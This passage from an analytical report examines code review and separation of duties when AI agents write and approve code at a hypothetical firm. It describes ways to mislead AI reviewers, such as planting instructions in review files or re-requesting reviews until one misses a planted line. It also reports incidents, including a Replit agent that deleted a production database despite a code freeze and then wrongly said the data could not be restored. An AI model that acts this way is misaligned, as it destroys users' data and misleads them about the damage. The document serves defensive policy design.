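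But the junior engineer is a second person. If Davis Lu had asked a junior colleague to write his kill switch, the colleague could have refused, asked why or told someone. An agent might also refuse a plainly malicious request, but Lu could then have split the job into innocent-looking pieces or tried a different agent without anyone else in the company knowing. A stolen account creates the same problem, since a thief with Ines's login could both request a change and approve it.

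The argument is more evenly balanced for honest mistakes. Ines may well notice that the agent rounded an amount in the wrong direction, but she is much less likely to notice an error in her own request. If she told the agent that only the yen and the won lack decimal places, she will check its code against the same false belief. She may also have spent an hour steering the agent towards this solution, which would make her about as attached to it as if she had written it herself.

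So Ines should read the change, because otherwise Martin would be the first person to look at the code. But someone else should give the required approval. Pellam could require the requester to read an agent's change before sending it for review, and accept approval only from someone who gave the agent no instructions about it. That would exclude Martin from approving the change if he had asked the agent for a late correction.

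A firm might reasonably let people approve spelling corrections they requested on a help page. It should then describe these as changes that one person can release, because calling this peer review would mislead customers and auditors.

The rule about requesters can't stop Ines and Martin from approving each other's agent-written changes without reading them, which even honest people might do when they're busy.

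### How much there is to review

Suppose a careful review takes 20 minutes. At 100 changes a week, Pellam's engineers would spend 33 hours a week reviewing, or about 1.7 hours each. At 250 changes, they would spend 83 hours, or 4.2 hours each, which is roughly half a working day. A firm can make time for that if it plans ahead.

However, the figure could be higher. In the study of the doubling mandate, the median change sizes were 41 and 66 lines. If every change grew from 41 lines to 66 and reading time grew in proportion, each review would take 32 minutes, for a total of 134 hours, or 6.7 hours per engineer. If agents also wrote nearly all the changes and requesters read them as carefully as the approvers did, the time per engineer would double to more than 13 hours, about a third of a 40-hour week.

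The work also won't spread evenly. Suppose 75 of the 250 changes affect refunds, which only four engineers understand. At 20 minutes each, those changes take 25 hours to review, so each of the four spends more than six hours a week reviewing them. When one goes on holiday, each of the other three spends more than eight.

Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers managing and correcting AI output in Atlassian's 2026 survey, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week also fell from 68% to 26% in a year. These are people's own estimates of their time, which are often unreliable, but a firm shouldn't assume that hours saved writing code will be available for review.

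### What reviewers do when the load doubles

The best evidence on reviewers' workload comes from a company whose chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

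He and colleagues distinguished reviews in which a person wrote a comment from silent approvals, in which nobody did. The share of pull requests with a commented review fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with a silent approval stayed at around half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals afterward. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention for careful review and to have approved most of the extra pull requests without commenting.

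A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code. If Martin reads a correct three-line fix, he may have nothing to add. The number of pull requests with a commented review also rose by about two-thirds, if 21% of a volume 3.1 times as large got one. Reviewers did more careful work in total than before, but the amount of code grew much faster.

When a person did review an AI-written pull request, the review wasn't obviously careless. After the mandate, those pull requests received about 9% more human comments, adjusted for size, than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Authors were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change.

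Follow-up fixes are a coarse measure of quality, as noted in the study, and would miss many outages and security flaws. The company also put no limit on AI spending and had many new repositories, so its experience is probably a poor guide for a bank with old systems. The findings on human attention are stronger than those on quality because they come from a direct count of what reviewers did.

### Faros's figure on unreviewed merges

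The 31.3% rise in changes merged without review comes from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which covers more than 4,000 teams. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest AI use. It counted a merge as unreviewed only if neither a person nor an agent had reviewed it.

Faros gives no starting level for the figure, which is also ambiguous. It could mean that the share of merges without review rose by 31.3%, but Faros also describes the result as "31% more PRs" without review, which could refer to their number. In that case, the share would have risen by only about 13%, because merges per developer rose by 16.2%, assuming teams stayed the same size.

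Its incident figures are also hard to reconcile. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merges per developer by 16.2%. In teams of constant size, that would imply about 36% more incidents per pull request, but Faros reports a rise of 242.7%. Each figure may come from a different group of companies. Even so, the assumption that AI triples the risk of each change would be a poor basis for planning.

Faros has a commercial interest in the subject: it sells software that measures engineering work, and its report advises companies to measure many of the things its product tracks. Faros also published only statistically significant correlations, which left out measures that AI didn't clearly affect. These are reasons to trust the direction of its results more than their size.

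The report mostly describes people using AI tools. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests on their own initiative, so the figures can't show how well firms review work triggered by a schedule or an alert.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests in public repositories had no human reviewer. The figure was about 22% for Copilot and about 67% for Claude Code. Authorship may explain part of that gap. If an agent works through Ines's account, she can read every line and merge the change without appearing as a reviewer, because she is listed as the author. If Copilot opens the pull request, the same reading can be recorded as a review. The sample is also small, and public projects often have nobody else to review a change.

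### DORA's findings on stability

DORA has studied the effects of AI on a larger scale, though through surveys. Its 2025 research again linked AI adoption with less stable software delivery (Google Cloud, 2025). DORA changed its definition of stability slightly in 2024, when it moved time to restore out of that category and added the rework rate, the share of deployments that are unplanned and made to deal with a problem in production (RedMonk, 2025). A less stable team therefore has more failed deployments, more unplanned repairs, or both.

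DORA's explanation is that AI increases the number of changes, which causes trouble where testing, version control and feedback are weak. Faros disagrees with the implied remedy of strengthening these practices, because it found the same deterioration in companies that had good engineering practices before they adopted AI. It also argues that surveys capture how productive developers feel before the consequences appear. Faros is right that telemetry can show things people haven't noticed, but it chose which measures to use, so its data is hard to treat as conclusive.

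The most recent DORA report, from 2026, is about the financial return on AI. @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade press, lists DORA's three reasons for an early dip in productivity. People need time to learn, they have to check much more generated code, and later steps such as testing and change approval become bottlenecks. The dip lasts one to three months before output climbs, according to DevOps Paradox's *DOP 365* (2026), which discusses the report. Review may take longer to recover, since in the study by He and colleagues, reviews with comments still hadn't returned to their earlier speed by April 2026.

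*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a personal blog post, reports that in DORA's financial model the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a firm adopts AI. The post also attributes to DORA a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. These two figures match Faros's, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The difference between 5% and 6% matters less than the number of changes. If Pellam's failure rate stayed at 5%, going from 100 changes a week to 250 would raise weekly failures from 5 to 12.5. At 6%, there would be 15. Three-quarters of the increase would come from volume alone, and a firm would have to deal with that part even if its agents wrote code as well as its engineers.

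### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, based on Financial Times reporting, reported that Amazon would now require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change. The rule followed a run of outages on Amazon's retail site. An internal briefing reportedly described a "trend of incidents" and linked it to changes made with generative AI.

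Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, writes that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the document and that someone had removed the reference to AI before the meeting. She also cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, told staff Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop.

Amazon disputes much of this account. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that "none involved AI-written code". In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

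Canadian Occupational Safety's later report, *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, describes temporary rules for about 335 critical retail systems, with additional approvals, more documentation and automated checks. If the report is accurate, Amazon did add approvals, but it chose which changes needed them based on the system affected, whether or not AI had helped write the changes. Treadwell's statement about "friction" and Amazon's denial could then both be true.

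The public record doesn't settle whether a sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes ever existed, so other firms shouldn't cite it as a precedent. They also shouldn't cite the outages as proof that AI-written code took down Amazon's shop. (AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had separately promised "mandatory peer review for production access" after an outage of its Cost Explorer service, and The Stack noted that it didn't specify who counted as a peer.)

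Pellam can still judge the reported rule on its merits. A senior engineer is more likely to know that the Chilean peso has no decimal places, or that a finance report depends on the refund table. But suppose Pellam has five senior engineers, the other 15 write three-quarters of the changes, and nearly every change involves AI. The senior engineers would have to review about 188 changes a week at 20 minutes each, or 12.5 hours per person. Within a month or two, they would probably approve most changes without checking them carefully.

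The rule would also depend on engineers admitting that they had used AI, and a two-day wait would give them a reason to hide it. It also might not have applied to the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, in which the tool gave advice but wrote no code. A rule based on which system a change affects avoids both problems.

### Smaller changes

Pellam can make each review easier by keeping changes small. DORA lists working in small batches among seven capabilities that improve the results of AI use, according to @IT's *AI支援開発で「伸びるチーム」「崩れるチーム」を分ける7つの能力、Googleが分析* (2026). Agents readily produce large blocks of code that are hard to review and test. Faros found that the average pull request had grown by 51.3%, and it recommends writing size guidelines into agents' instructions. It also recommends that each pull request make sense in production on its own, so that an agent can't cut one change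 into four meaningless pieces.

Splitting a change leaves reviewers with at least as much to read. If a reviewer spends five minutes of every review working out what the change is for, four small reviews take 15 minutes longer than one large one. Pellam still benefits, because Martin is more likely to read 50 lines properly than 200.

A line limit is crude, though. Renaming a function may change 300 lines and take two minutes to check, while a one-line edit to the deployment workflow could need half an hour of review. Pellam could set a limit of, say, 200 lines and let a code owner grant exceptions.

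### A limit on open pull requests

Another approach is to limit agents to the number of changes people can review. Suppose Pellam's engineers each spend three hours a week on review, for a total of 60 hours. At 20 minutes per change, they can review 180 changes a week. If agents produce 250, the backlog grows by 70 a week and reaches 280 after four weeks. At that point people start approving changes unread, because customers and managers notice the delay but not the missing review.

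If each engineer could have only two agent-written pull requests open at a time, no more than 40 could be waiting. At 180 reviews a week, or 36 a working day, the team could clear a full queue in a little over a day. Once Ines reached her limit, she would have to get one change through review before starting another, which would also leave her time to review other people's changes.

The limit would cut Pellam's output from 250 changes a week to 180. But on these assumptions Pellam could only ever review 180 properly, so the other 70 were reaching production with little or no review.

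The limit has to apply to the requester, since Ines could otherwise start a second agent. It should also cover pull requests from agents that work through an engineer's account. GitHub can't reliably tell those from handwritten ones, so Pellam might find it easier to limit all pull requests. Engineers might then pack more into each one, so this remedy works best with a size limit.

Distributing reviews better also helps. GitLab now recommends a reviewer for each merge request based on workload, time zone, availability and expertise. That could relieve an overworked engineer, but Pellam would still have to train someone to get a fifth reviewer who understands refunds.

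### Review by risk

Faros proposes choosing the reviewer according to risk, with people reading changes to high-stakes systems, security-sensitive code and services that customers use. This would direct more attention to the changes that could do the most damage, which a size limit or a cap on open pull requests does not do. Amazon's reported reset similarly applied stricter review to its most critical systems.

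At Pellam, the numbers might look like this:

| Kind of change | Changes a week | Review by the approver | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds, ledger, access rights and the pipeline | 50 | 40 minutes, by a code owner | 33 |
| Ordinary features and fixes | 125 | 20 minutes, by any qualified colleague | 42 |
| Help pages and other text | 75 | 5 minutes, by any colleague | 6 |

The total is about 81 hours, almost the same as giving all 250 changes 20 minutes each, but the 50 most dangerous changes now get twice as much time. Pellam should also require the requester to read the code for those 50 first, which would add to the total.

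The scheme can fail if people put changes in the wrong group. Ines has a reason to call her own change minor when she is in a hurry, and an agent may describe a change inaccurately. Pellam should therefore sort changes by the files they affect, using rules that neither Ines nor the agent can edit alone. These rules can still misclassify a change, because a help page may promise customers a refund within three days, and a settings file may contain the number that determines every fee. Any reviewer should be able to move a change into a stricter group, but only a code owner should be able to move one out.

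He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, then tracking which code people no longer read. Pellam could add a random check, with someone giving a full 20 minutes to five of the 75 low-risk changes each week. If those checks keep turning up real faults, the low-risk category is too broad.

Review by risk should be the first remedy because it makes better use of whatever time people have. It doesn't reduce the time needed, so Pellam still has to set aside about four hours a week for each engineer, and more for those who own the refund code. If Pellam can't, the engineers should give their agents fewer tasks.

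## Deciding whether an AI reviewer may approve

Reviewing by risk gives dangerous changes more attention, but it still takes Pellam about 81 hours a week. An AI reviewer could approve the low-risk changes, so nobody would have to read them before the merge. It may catch honest mistakes about as well as a busy colleague does. It protects much less against a dishonest engineer or a stolen account, because no second person has to agree to the change.

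### Comments, assessments and approvals

A comment is about particular lines of code. If Copilot comments that the yen fix doesn't cover the won, Ines can correct the code, or she can mark the comment as resolved and merge once Martin has approved. GitHub labels each comment high, medium or low in severity. Since August 2026, engineers have also been able to record why they resolved a comment, as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" (GitHub, 2026). Ines can't dispute a comment with Copilot, because it doesn't see replies.

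A recommendation covers the whole pull request. GitHub calls it an approval assessment, and every Copilot review now includes one. It does not affect the merge, though Martin may read less carefully after seeing a favourable one.

An approval satisfies the merge rule. If Pellam requires one approval and Copilot gives it, Ines can merge without Martin.

GitHub's older and newer documentation conflict on whether Copilot can approve a pull request. In September 2025, GitHub wrote that Copilot "always" left a comment, so its reviews never counted towards required approvals or blocked a merge. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced a public preview of Copilot approvals that do count. By 21 September, it had changed the documentation to say that Copilot's reviews don't count "by default". A firm whose policy assumes that Copilot can't approve should recheck its settings.

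On GitHub, Copilot's approvals are off until an administrator turns them on. An enterprise can keep them off everywhere or let its organisations decide. An organisation can turn them on or off for all its repositories, select particular ones, or let each repository's administrators decide. Those administrators can also limit Copilot to certain file paths. Pellam should decide for the whole organisation, because otherwise one repository administrator could replace Martin with Copilot by changing a setting.

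*GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026) suggests letting Copilot approve documentation and test fixtures (sample data for tests) while people approve authentication and payments. Documentation is a sensible start, but test fixtures are riskier because Ines could get Copilot's approval to remove the Korean won from the test data, and her faulty refund change would then reach Martin with every test passing.

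New commits dismiss Copilot's approval, as they dismiss a colleague's under Pellam's rules. Copilot doesn't review the code again unless someone asks it to or the firm has turned on reviews of new pushes.

Copilot's approval may also not cover every file in a change. *GitHub Copilot code review*, a guide by Qodo, a competitor, points out that Copilot skips several file types, including the files that list a program's dependencies. Since June 2026, GitHub has also let administrators exclude other paths from what Copilot may read (GitHub, 2026). Pellam shouldn't let Copilot approve changes to any path it can't read.

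A pull request can even change the instructions for its own review. Copilot takes them from the branch under review, which helps engineers test new instructions but also lets Ines add a line telling Copilot to ignore currency rules. Pellam's platform team already owns the `.github` folder, where some of these instructions live. Copilot also reads several files outside it, so Pellam should add them to CODEOWNERS:

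```
AGENTS.md    @pellam/platform
CLAUDE.md    @pellam/platform
GEMINI.md    @pellam/platform
REVIEW.md    @pellam/platform
```

The code owner rule should also stay on for refunds and the pipeline. Copilot isn't on either team, so its approval shouldn't satisfy that rule even if someone sets the permitted paths wrongly. Pellam should test this with a pull request that changes both a help page and a harmless file in the refunds folder.

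### Can Copilot approve its own agent's work?

GitHub doesn't say in its announcement or its September 2026 documentation whether Copilot can approve a pull request that Copilot's own coding agent wrote, but the available details suggest that it can. GitHub describes approvals in general terms and lists no exception for agents. A few days before announcing approvals, it extended full Copilot reviews to pull requests from its own agent. The reviewer also has a separate account, `copilot-pull-request-reviewer[bot]`, so the rule that stops authors from approving their own work might not apply.

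Pellam should assume that Copilot can approve these changes until a test shows otherwise. Ines could ask the agent to add a line to a file that no program reads, request a Copilot review, and try to merge.

If the merge succeeds, no second person has to take part. Ines types a sentence, the agent writes the code, Copilot approves it and Ines merges it. GitHub won't let Ines approve a change she requested, yet it would accept approval from another part of the product she used to write it. A thief with her login could do the same, and nothing would prompt Copilot to check with her about the change, as Martin might.

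The review is also less useful in this case. Copilot's agent now runs Copilot code review on its changes and improves them before opening the pull request, according to *GitHub Doubles Down on Agentic Workflows*, a practitioner's blog post. Any fault still in the code has therefore already passed that review once.

A firm can still let an AI reviewer approve changes to some files. It should then treat those changes as ones a single person can release, and choose the files with that in mind.

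### How many defects AI reviewers find

GitHub published figures on 30 November 2026, in a post that Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) reproduces. It had rebuilt Copilot's reviews into three tiers, each of which combines the findings of several AI reviewers on the same change. GitHub tested the two cheaper tiers in experiments involving 1.4 million pull requests, and the Max tier on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft.

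| Tier | Precision | Recall | Median time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 69% | 57% | 3.8 minutes | $0.27 |
| Balanced | 75% | 61% | 3.9 minutes | $1.50 |
| Max | 73% | 67% | 12.4 minutes | $9.27 |

Precision is the share of findings that are real issues, and recall is the share of real issues that the reviewer finds. Balanced therefore misses about four issues in ten. It probably misses more, because GitHub can count an issue only if another agent or a person found it. For example, if nobody on a pull request knows that the Chilean peso has no decimal places, missing a bug caused by that mistake doesn't lower Copilot's measured recall.

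GitHub sells the product, but other vendors' figures are no better. Qodo planted 580 issues in 100 real pull requests and compared eight review tools. Qodo's own tool ranked first, with an F1 score of 60.1% (F1 combines precision and recall). GitHub's tiers have F1 scores of 62%, 67% and 69%, but each company chose its own test, so the two sets of scores can't show which tool is better.

The academic paper *CR-Bench* gives another reason for caution. It tested two kinds of review agent on two leading models and found that the agents can produce a lot of noise for each useful finding.

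Passing tests doesn't show that a change should be approved. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to judge 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers would have rejected many changes that an automated grader had passed. The reasons they could give included broken core functions, damage to other code and poor quality.

### Why a good commenter can be a poor approver

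Pellam needs to know how often Copilot approves pull requests that it should have refused, but GitHub's figures cover only comments.

In *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, GitHub's guiding idea for comments is that "silence is better than noise". That makes sense while Martin also reads the code, because leaving a doubtful line without a comment does little harm and saves him from false alarms. But if the AI reviewer's silence leads to an approval, code it had doubts about can be merged without anyone knowing about them.

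The Lite tier shows how this could happen. Four AI reviewers examine the change, and Copilot suppresses any finding that too few of them share. In GitHub's example, each reviewer has a 60% chance of flagging a certain bug. With three independent reviewers, the chance that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. That drops to about 65% for at least two reviewers and about 22% for all three. Requiring agreement improves the comments, but it makes the approval less reliable because Copilot is more likely to suppress a real bug.

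An approver should instead send the change to a person if any one of the three objects. A false alarm would take up 20 minutes of a colleague's time, which is much less harmful than a faulty refund.

AI reviewers can also reach a different conclusion when they review the same code again. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) identifies this instability as a weakness of current review agents, along with seeing little beyond the changed lines. Suppose each review has a 60% chance of catching a line that Ines planted. If she can request three reviews, the chance that at least one misses the line is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

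Martin would remember refusing the change yesterday. To give the AI reviewer's refusal the same force, Pellam can require a person to approve any pull request that the AI reviewer has refused once. The rule should still apply if Ines closes the pull request and opens another with the same code. Text inside a change can also mislead an AI reviewer, so its approval is weak evidence when the author wants to deceive it.

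### Do AI reviewers share the author's errors?

The 94% in GitHub's example depends on the reviewers being independent. If a model always found the same six bugs in ten and never found the other four, it would still find 60% on average, but running it again would add nothing. Real reviewers fall between these two cases. GitHub found diminishing returns after the third run of the same model, and some bugs that a given model rarely flagged however many times it ran.

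Using two models from different companies helps a little. On GitHub's own benchmark, at a cost of $3 per pull request, repeated runs of either OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found at most 61.3% of critical bugs. A mixture of the two found 66.2%, which reduced the number of missed bugs by only about one-eighth.

This comparison concerns reviewers that miss the same bugs. It doesn't test whether a model is especially bad at finding faults in its own code, though that is a reasonable guess. The Balanced tier uses three GPT-6.1 Sol reviewers and has GPT-6 Astra combine their findings, so if the coding agent also runs on GPT-6.1 Sol, the model that wrote the code reviews it three times.

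Tech Trenches, a developer's account of his own work with agents, describes one AI review that succeeded and one that failed. In the first, a fresh look by the same model that wrote the code was enough to catch a serious security flaw, which would have let any user write to anyone else's chat. In the second, two AI reviewers defended a rule that hid the copy button from visitors who weren't logged in, on the grounds that those visitors were "read-only". The rule was wrong because copying text changes nothing on the server. When the developer pointed this out, the same model fixed it in two lines.

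This is one person's experience, but the pattern is plausible. The reviewers could catch a mistake in how a plan was carried out and still accept a mistake in the plan itself. An AI reviewer that reads Ines's request may likewise accept her false belief about currencies. Pellam should choose a reviewer model from a different company than the agent's, because this costs little, but should expect a modest improvement at most.

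### Mirage's policy

The software company Mirage published a policy on its engineering blog, *10x Faster Change Management*, that lets an AI reviewer approve most changes. By May 2026, the Hacker News user nickdirienzo had shared it there under the title *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore*.

Mirage's starting position was much like Pellam's. Its output of changes had grown by 146% in a year, adjusted for headcount, and an engineer had to approve every one. (The post also describes this growth as nearly a doubling, which would be less than 100%.) Mirage worked out a new policy with Richey May, its SOC 2 auditor. A change now goes through these steps:

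1. When an engineer opens a pull request, and again whenever it changes, a workflow compares the affected files with a list of high-risk paths. One match makes the whole pull request high-risk.
2. A high-risk change needs approval from a person who isn't its author. The workflow also removes any label left over from an earlier AI approval.
3. For any other change, Claude Opus reads the edits, comments on problems and ends with a recommendation.
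4. A separate step turns that recommendation into a formal GitHub review from a bot account. Anything less than a clear approval, such as "Conditionally Approve", becomes a request for changes.
5. Every week, a person reviews all the changes that the AI reviewer approved and that engineers merged.

The high-risk list covers infrastructure, the pipeline, environment settings, login tokens, database migrations, encryption, the boundaries between customers' data, and outside dependencies. It also covers the script and the workflow that classify changes, so nobody can shorten the list with only an AI approval.

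Several of these choices are worth copying. One risky file is enough to rule out AI approval, so an engineer can't hide it among 50 harmless ones. Because refusal is the default, a vague or badly formatted recommendation takes some human time but doesn't release anything. Mirage also checks every AI-approved merge afterwards, not just a sample, and uses what it finds to improve the tooling.

However, anyone who gets the bot account's credential can approve a low-risk change without any AI review. Pellam would have to keep that credential away from workflows on side branches, as it does with the production password.

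This is Mirage's own account of agreeing on a plan with its auditor, not an audit report on a year of merges made under that plan. Other auditors may respond differently.

### File paths stand in for risk

Mirage classifies a change by where its files are, while the harm depends on what the change does. Here is how Mirage's condensed list, as published, would classify some changes at Pellam if its folders had similar names:

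| Change | Result | Likely harm at Pellam |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in a comment in a Dockerfile | High-risk | None |
| Add an outside software package | High-risk | Possibly serious |
| Change how refunds are calculated | Low-risk | Wrong payments |
| Change a rounding function that refunds and fees both use | Low-risk | Wrong payments |
| Remove the Chilean peso from a currency test | Low-risk | A later fault passes its tests |

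The case in the first row wastes a few minutes, but the last three are more serious. Under Mirage's rule, anything not on the list is low-risk, so Pellam could solve only part of the problem by adding its refunds folder. The rounding function might be in a general folder, and next month somebody might create a new payments folder that no pattern matches.

Mirage's AI reviewer defaults to refusal when its recommendation is unclear. The risk classification should also default to the cautious option. Pellam could list low-risk paths, such as help pages, translations and the internal styling of its website, and treat everything else as high-risk. If someone forgot to list a low-risk folder, people would have to review changes to it until it was added. The disadvantage is that fewer changes would qualify for AI approval, especially at first.

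Even a careful list of low-risk paths can't catch a wrong refund promise on a help page. The AI reviewer can help if Pellam allows it, like any other reviewer, to make the review of a change stricter but never looser. It should ask for a person to review any change that seems to affect money, access or a promise to customers, whatever the path. If it misses one, Pellam is no worse off than with the path list alone.

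### The policy at Pellam

Suppose 60% of Pellam's 250 weekly changes are low-risk. People would review the other 100 before the merge, which takes 33 hours at 20 minutes each. Checking the 150 low-risk changes after the merge takes another five hours at two minutes each. The middle row below uses a smaller low-risk share, which is closer to the previous section's estimate that only 75 changes affected help pages and other text.

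| Low-risk share | Review before merge | Check afterwards | Total | Per engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 hours | None | 83 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 30% | 58 hours | 2.5 hours | 61 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 60% | 33 hours | 5 hours | 38 hours | 1.9 hours |

To reach 60%, Pellam would have to count about 75 ordinary features and fixes as low-risk. The saving comes entirely from people reading less code. If they later spent a full 20 minutes on each of the 150 changes, the total would return to 83 hours.

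Two minutes is enough to see whether a change belonged in the low-risk group and whether its description matches the files, but not to find a subtle bug. The weekly check therefore tests the classification more than the code, so Pellam still needs the random full reviews described in the previous section.

Those full reviews take a long time to show that the fault rate is low. As a rough rule, if a firm examines n changes and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as 3/n. Ten full reviews a week would take Pellam 3.3 hours. After five weeks without a fault, the rate could still be 6%, and Pellam would need 30 weeks without a fault to be reasonably sure that it was below 1%. The calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every fault, so the real uncertainty is greater.

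If Pellam checked only on Fridays, a bad change merged just after one check could run in production for almost a week. Checking 30 changes each working day would take an hour. The total would still be five hours a week, but no change would wait more than one working day. The person checking shouldn't have requested or merged the changes, and should be able to undo them.

AI approval of the low-risk group looks defensible as far as honest mistakes are concerned. If 1 in 100 of those changes carried a harmful fault, or 1.5 a week, an AI reviewer that catches 61% would let through about 0.6 a week. A colleague who catches half would let through 0.75, and a tired one who catches a quarter would let through 1.1. But if Pellam classified changes badly and the rate was 4 in 100, the AI reviewer would let through more than two faults a week. Which changes Pellam classifies as low-risk matters more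 than whether a person or an AI reviews them.

When a dishonest engineer or someone using a stolen account makes a change, no other person sees it until the daily check, after it has reached production. That delay is tolerable for a help page, which Pellam can correct in minutes, but not for refunds, where the money may be gone before anyone looks.

Pellam also handles card payments, and under PCI DSS it should have a person approve what goes into production. The manager who approves each release could approve the AI-approved changes too, if the release lists them separately. Since August 2026, GitHub has labelled each review with the effort level used (GitHub, 2026), so the manager can also see whether Copilot did a Lite review or a more thorough one.

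Before letting Copilot approve any changes, Pellam can use the assessments Copilot already gives to measure the missing error rate. For four weeks, engineers review low-risk changes and request Copilot's review only after deciding, so that its assessment doesn't influence them. Pellam then counts the changes that engineers sent back but Copilot would have approved. If engineers sent back 40 changes and Copilot would have approved 15 of them, Pellam should read those 15 before it decides. If all 15 disagreements are about wording, that is a reason to let Copilot approve changes to help pages, but if even one involves a payment, the list of low-risk paths needs to be shorter.

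## Closing routes to production outside the pipeline

Approval rules for human or AI reviewers apply only to changes that arrive as pull requests. An agent with a production database password can change the database without opening one. GitHub would block the agent's code until Martin approved it, but the database would run the agent's command immediately, because it checks only the password and the permissions attached to that password.

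Suppose Ines asks an agent on her laptop to find out why a customer's refund is stuck. The agent could change production by any of these routes without touching the repository:

| Route | What the agent could do | What would let it in |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud console, the provider's management website | Delete the refund service | A browser where Ines is still logged in |
| Command line | Replace the refund service's settings | A saved cloud login |
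| Database connection | Mark the refund as paid | A password in a settings file |
| Configuration tool | Raise the refund limit for every customer | An access key for the tool |

Firms easily overlook configuration tools as a route to production. As paddo points out, the fastest ways to alter a running system usually bypass the code pipeline, and more people can use them with less review. In November 2025, a change to database permissions at the network company Cloudflare made a generated file too large for the software that read it, causing an outage of nearly six hours. The outage also required a fault in that software, so controlling configuration doesn't replace reviewing code.

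### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business had an outage in AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said the outage lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

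Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally have required. The employees also described an earlier disruption involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer.

Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was mainly disputing where it happened.

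Both accounts describe a December outage of one service in mainland China during work that involved an AI tool. In both, the engineer had enough access to cause the damage, and Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access. The accounts differ on the cause. Amazon calls the outage "brief" without giving its length, and TechTarget noted that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

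Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the outage. But an engineer fixing a cost report would rarely think of deleting the whole environment, so an overly broad role may be more dangerous when an agent uses it. The Decoder observed that blaming the user is hard to reconcile with adding safeguards only after the outage. Amazon's own control was weak if one engineer's mistake was enough to cause the outage.

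Amazon's promise of peer review is a sensible response to either account. Unlike the disputed March 2026 sign-off rule for AI-assisted code, it covers access. However, The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't say whether the review applies to an agent's access.

### The Replit deletion

The facts of a July 2025 incident on Replit, where people build and host apps by instructing an agent, are much less disputed. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app there when the agent deleted his production database. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

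Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. After the deletion, the agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025).

The agent could reach the live data because the app used one database for both development and production, which Lemkin hadn't realised. His instructions were therefore the only protection. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post that NDTV reproduced that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible." Replit then began giving apps separate development and production databases.

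Replit says its agent can no longer modify the production database and can read production data only through a read-only replica. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes the app. Before applying them, Replit flags any that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy of production with the changes applied, and waits for approval.

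This would probably have prevented Lemkin's loss. But it isn't separation of duties, because the same person can request and approve. That is reasonable only for someone building an app alone.

### Two deletions in 2026

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Grigorev (2026) describes a deletion he watched happen. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform records what it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform treated his existing systems as missing and began creating duplicates.

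Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to his new computer and didn't notice when the agent replaced the current file with it. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let the command run.

It deleted the production systems behind an online course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. It also deleted the automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

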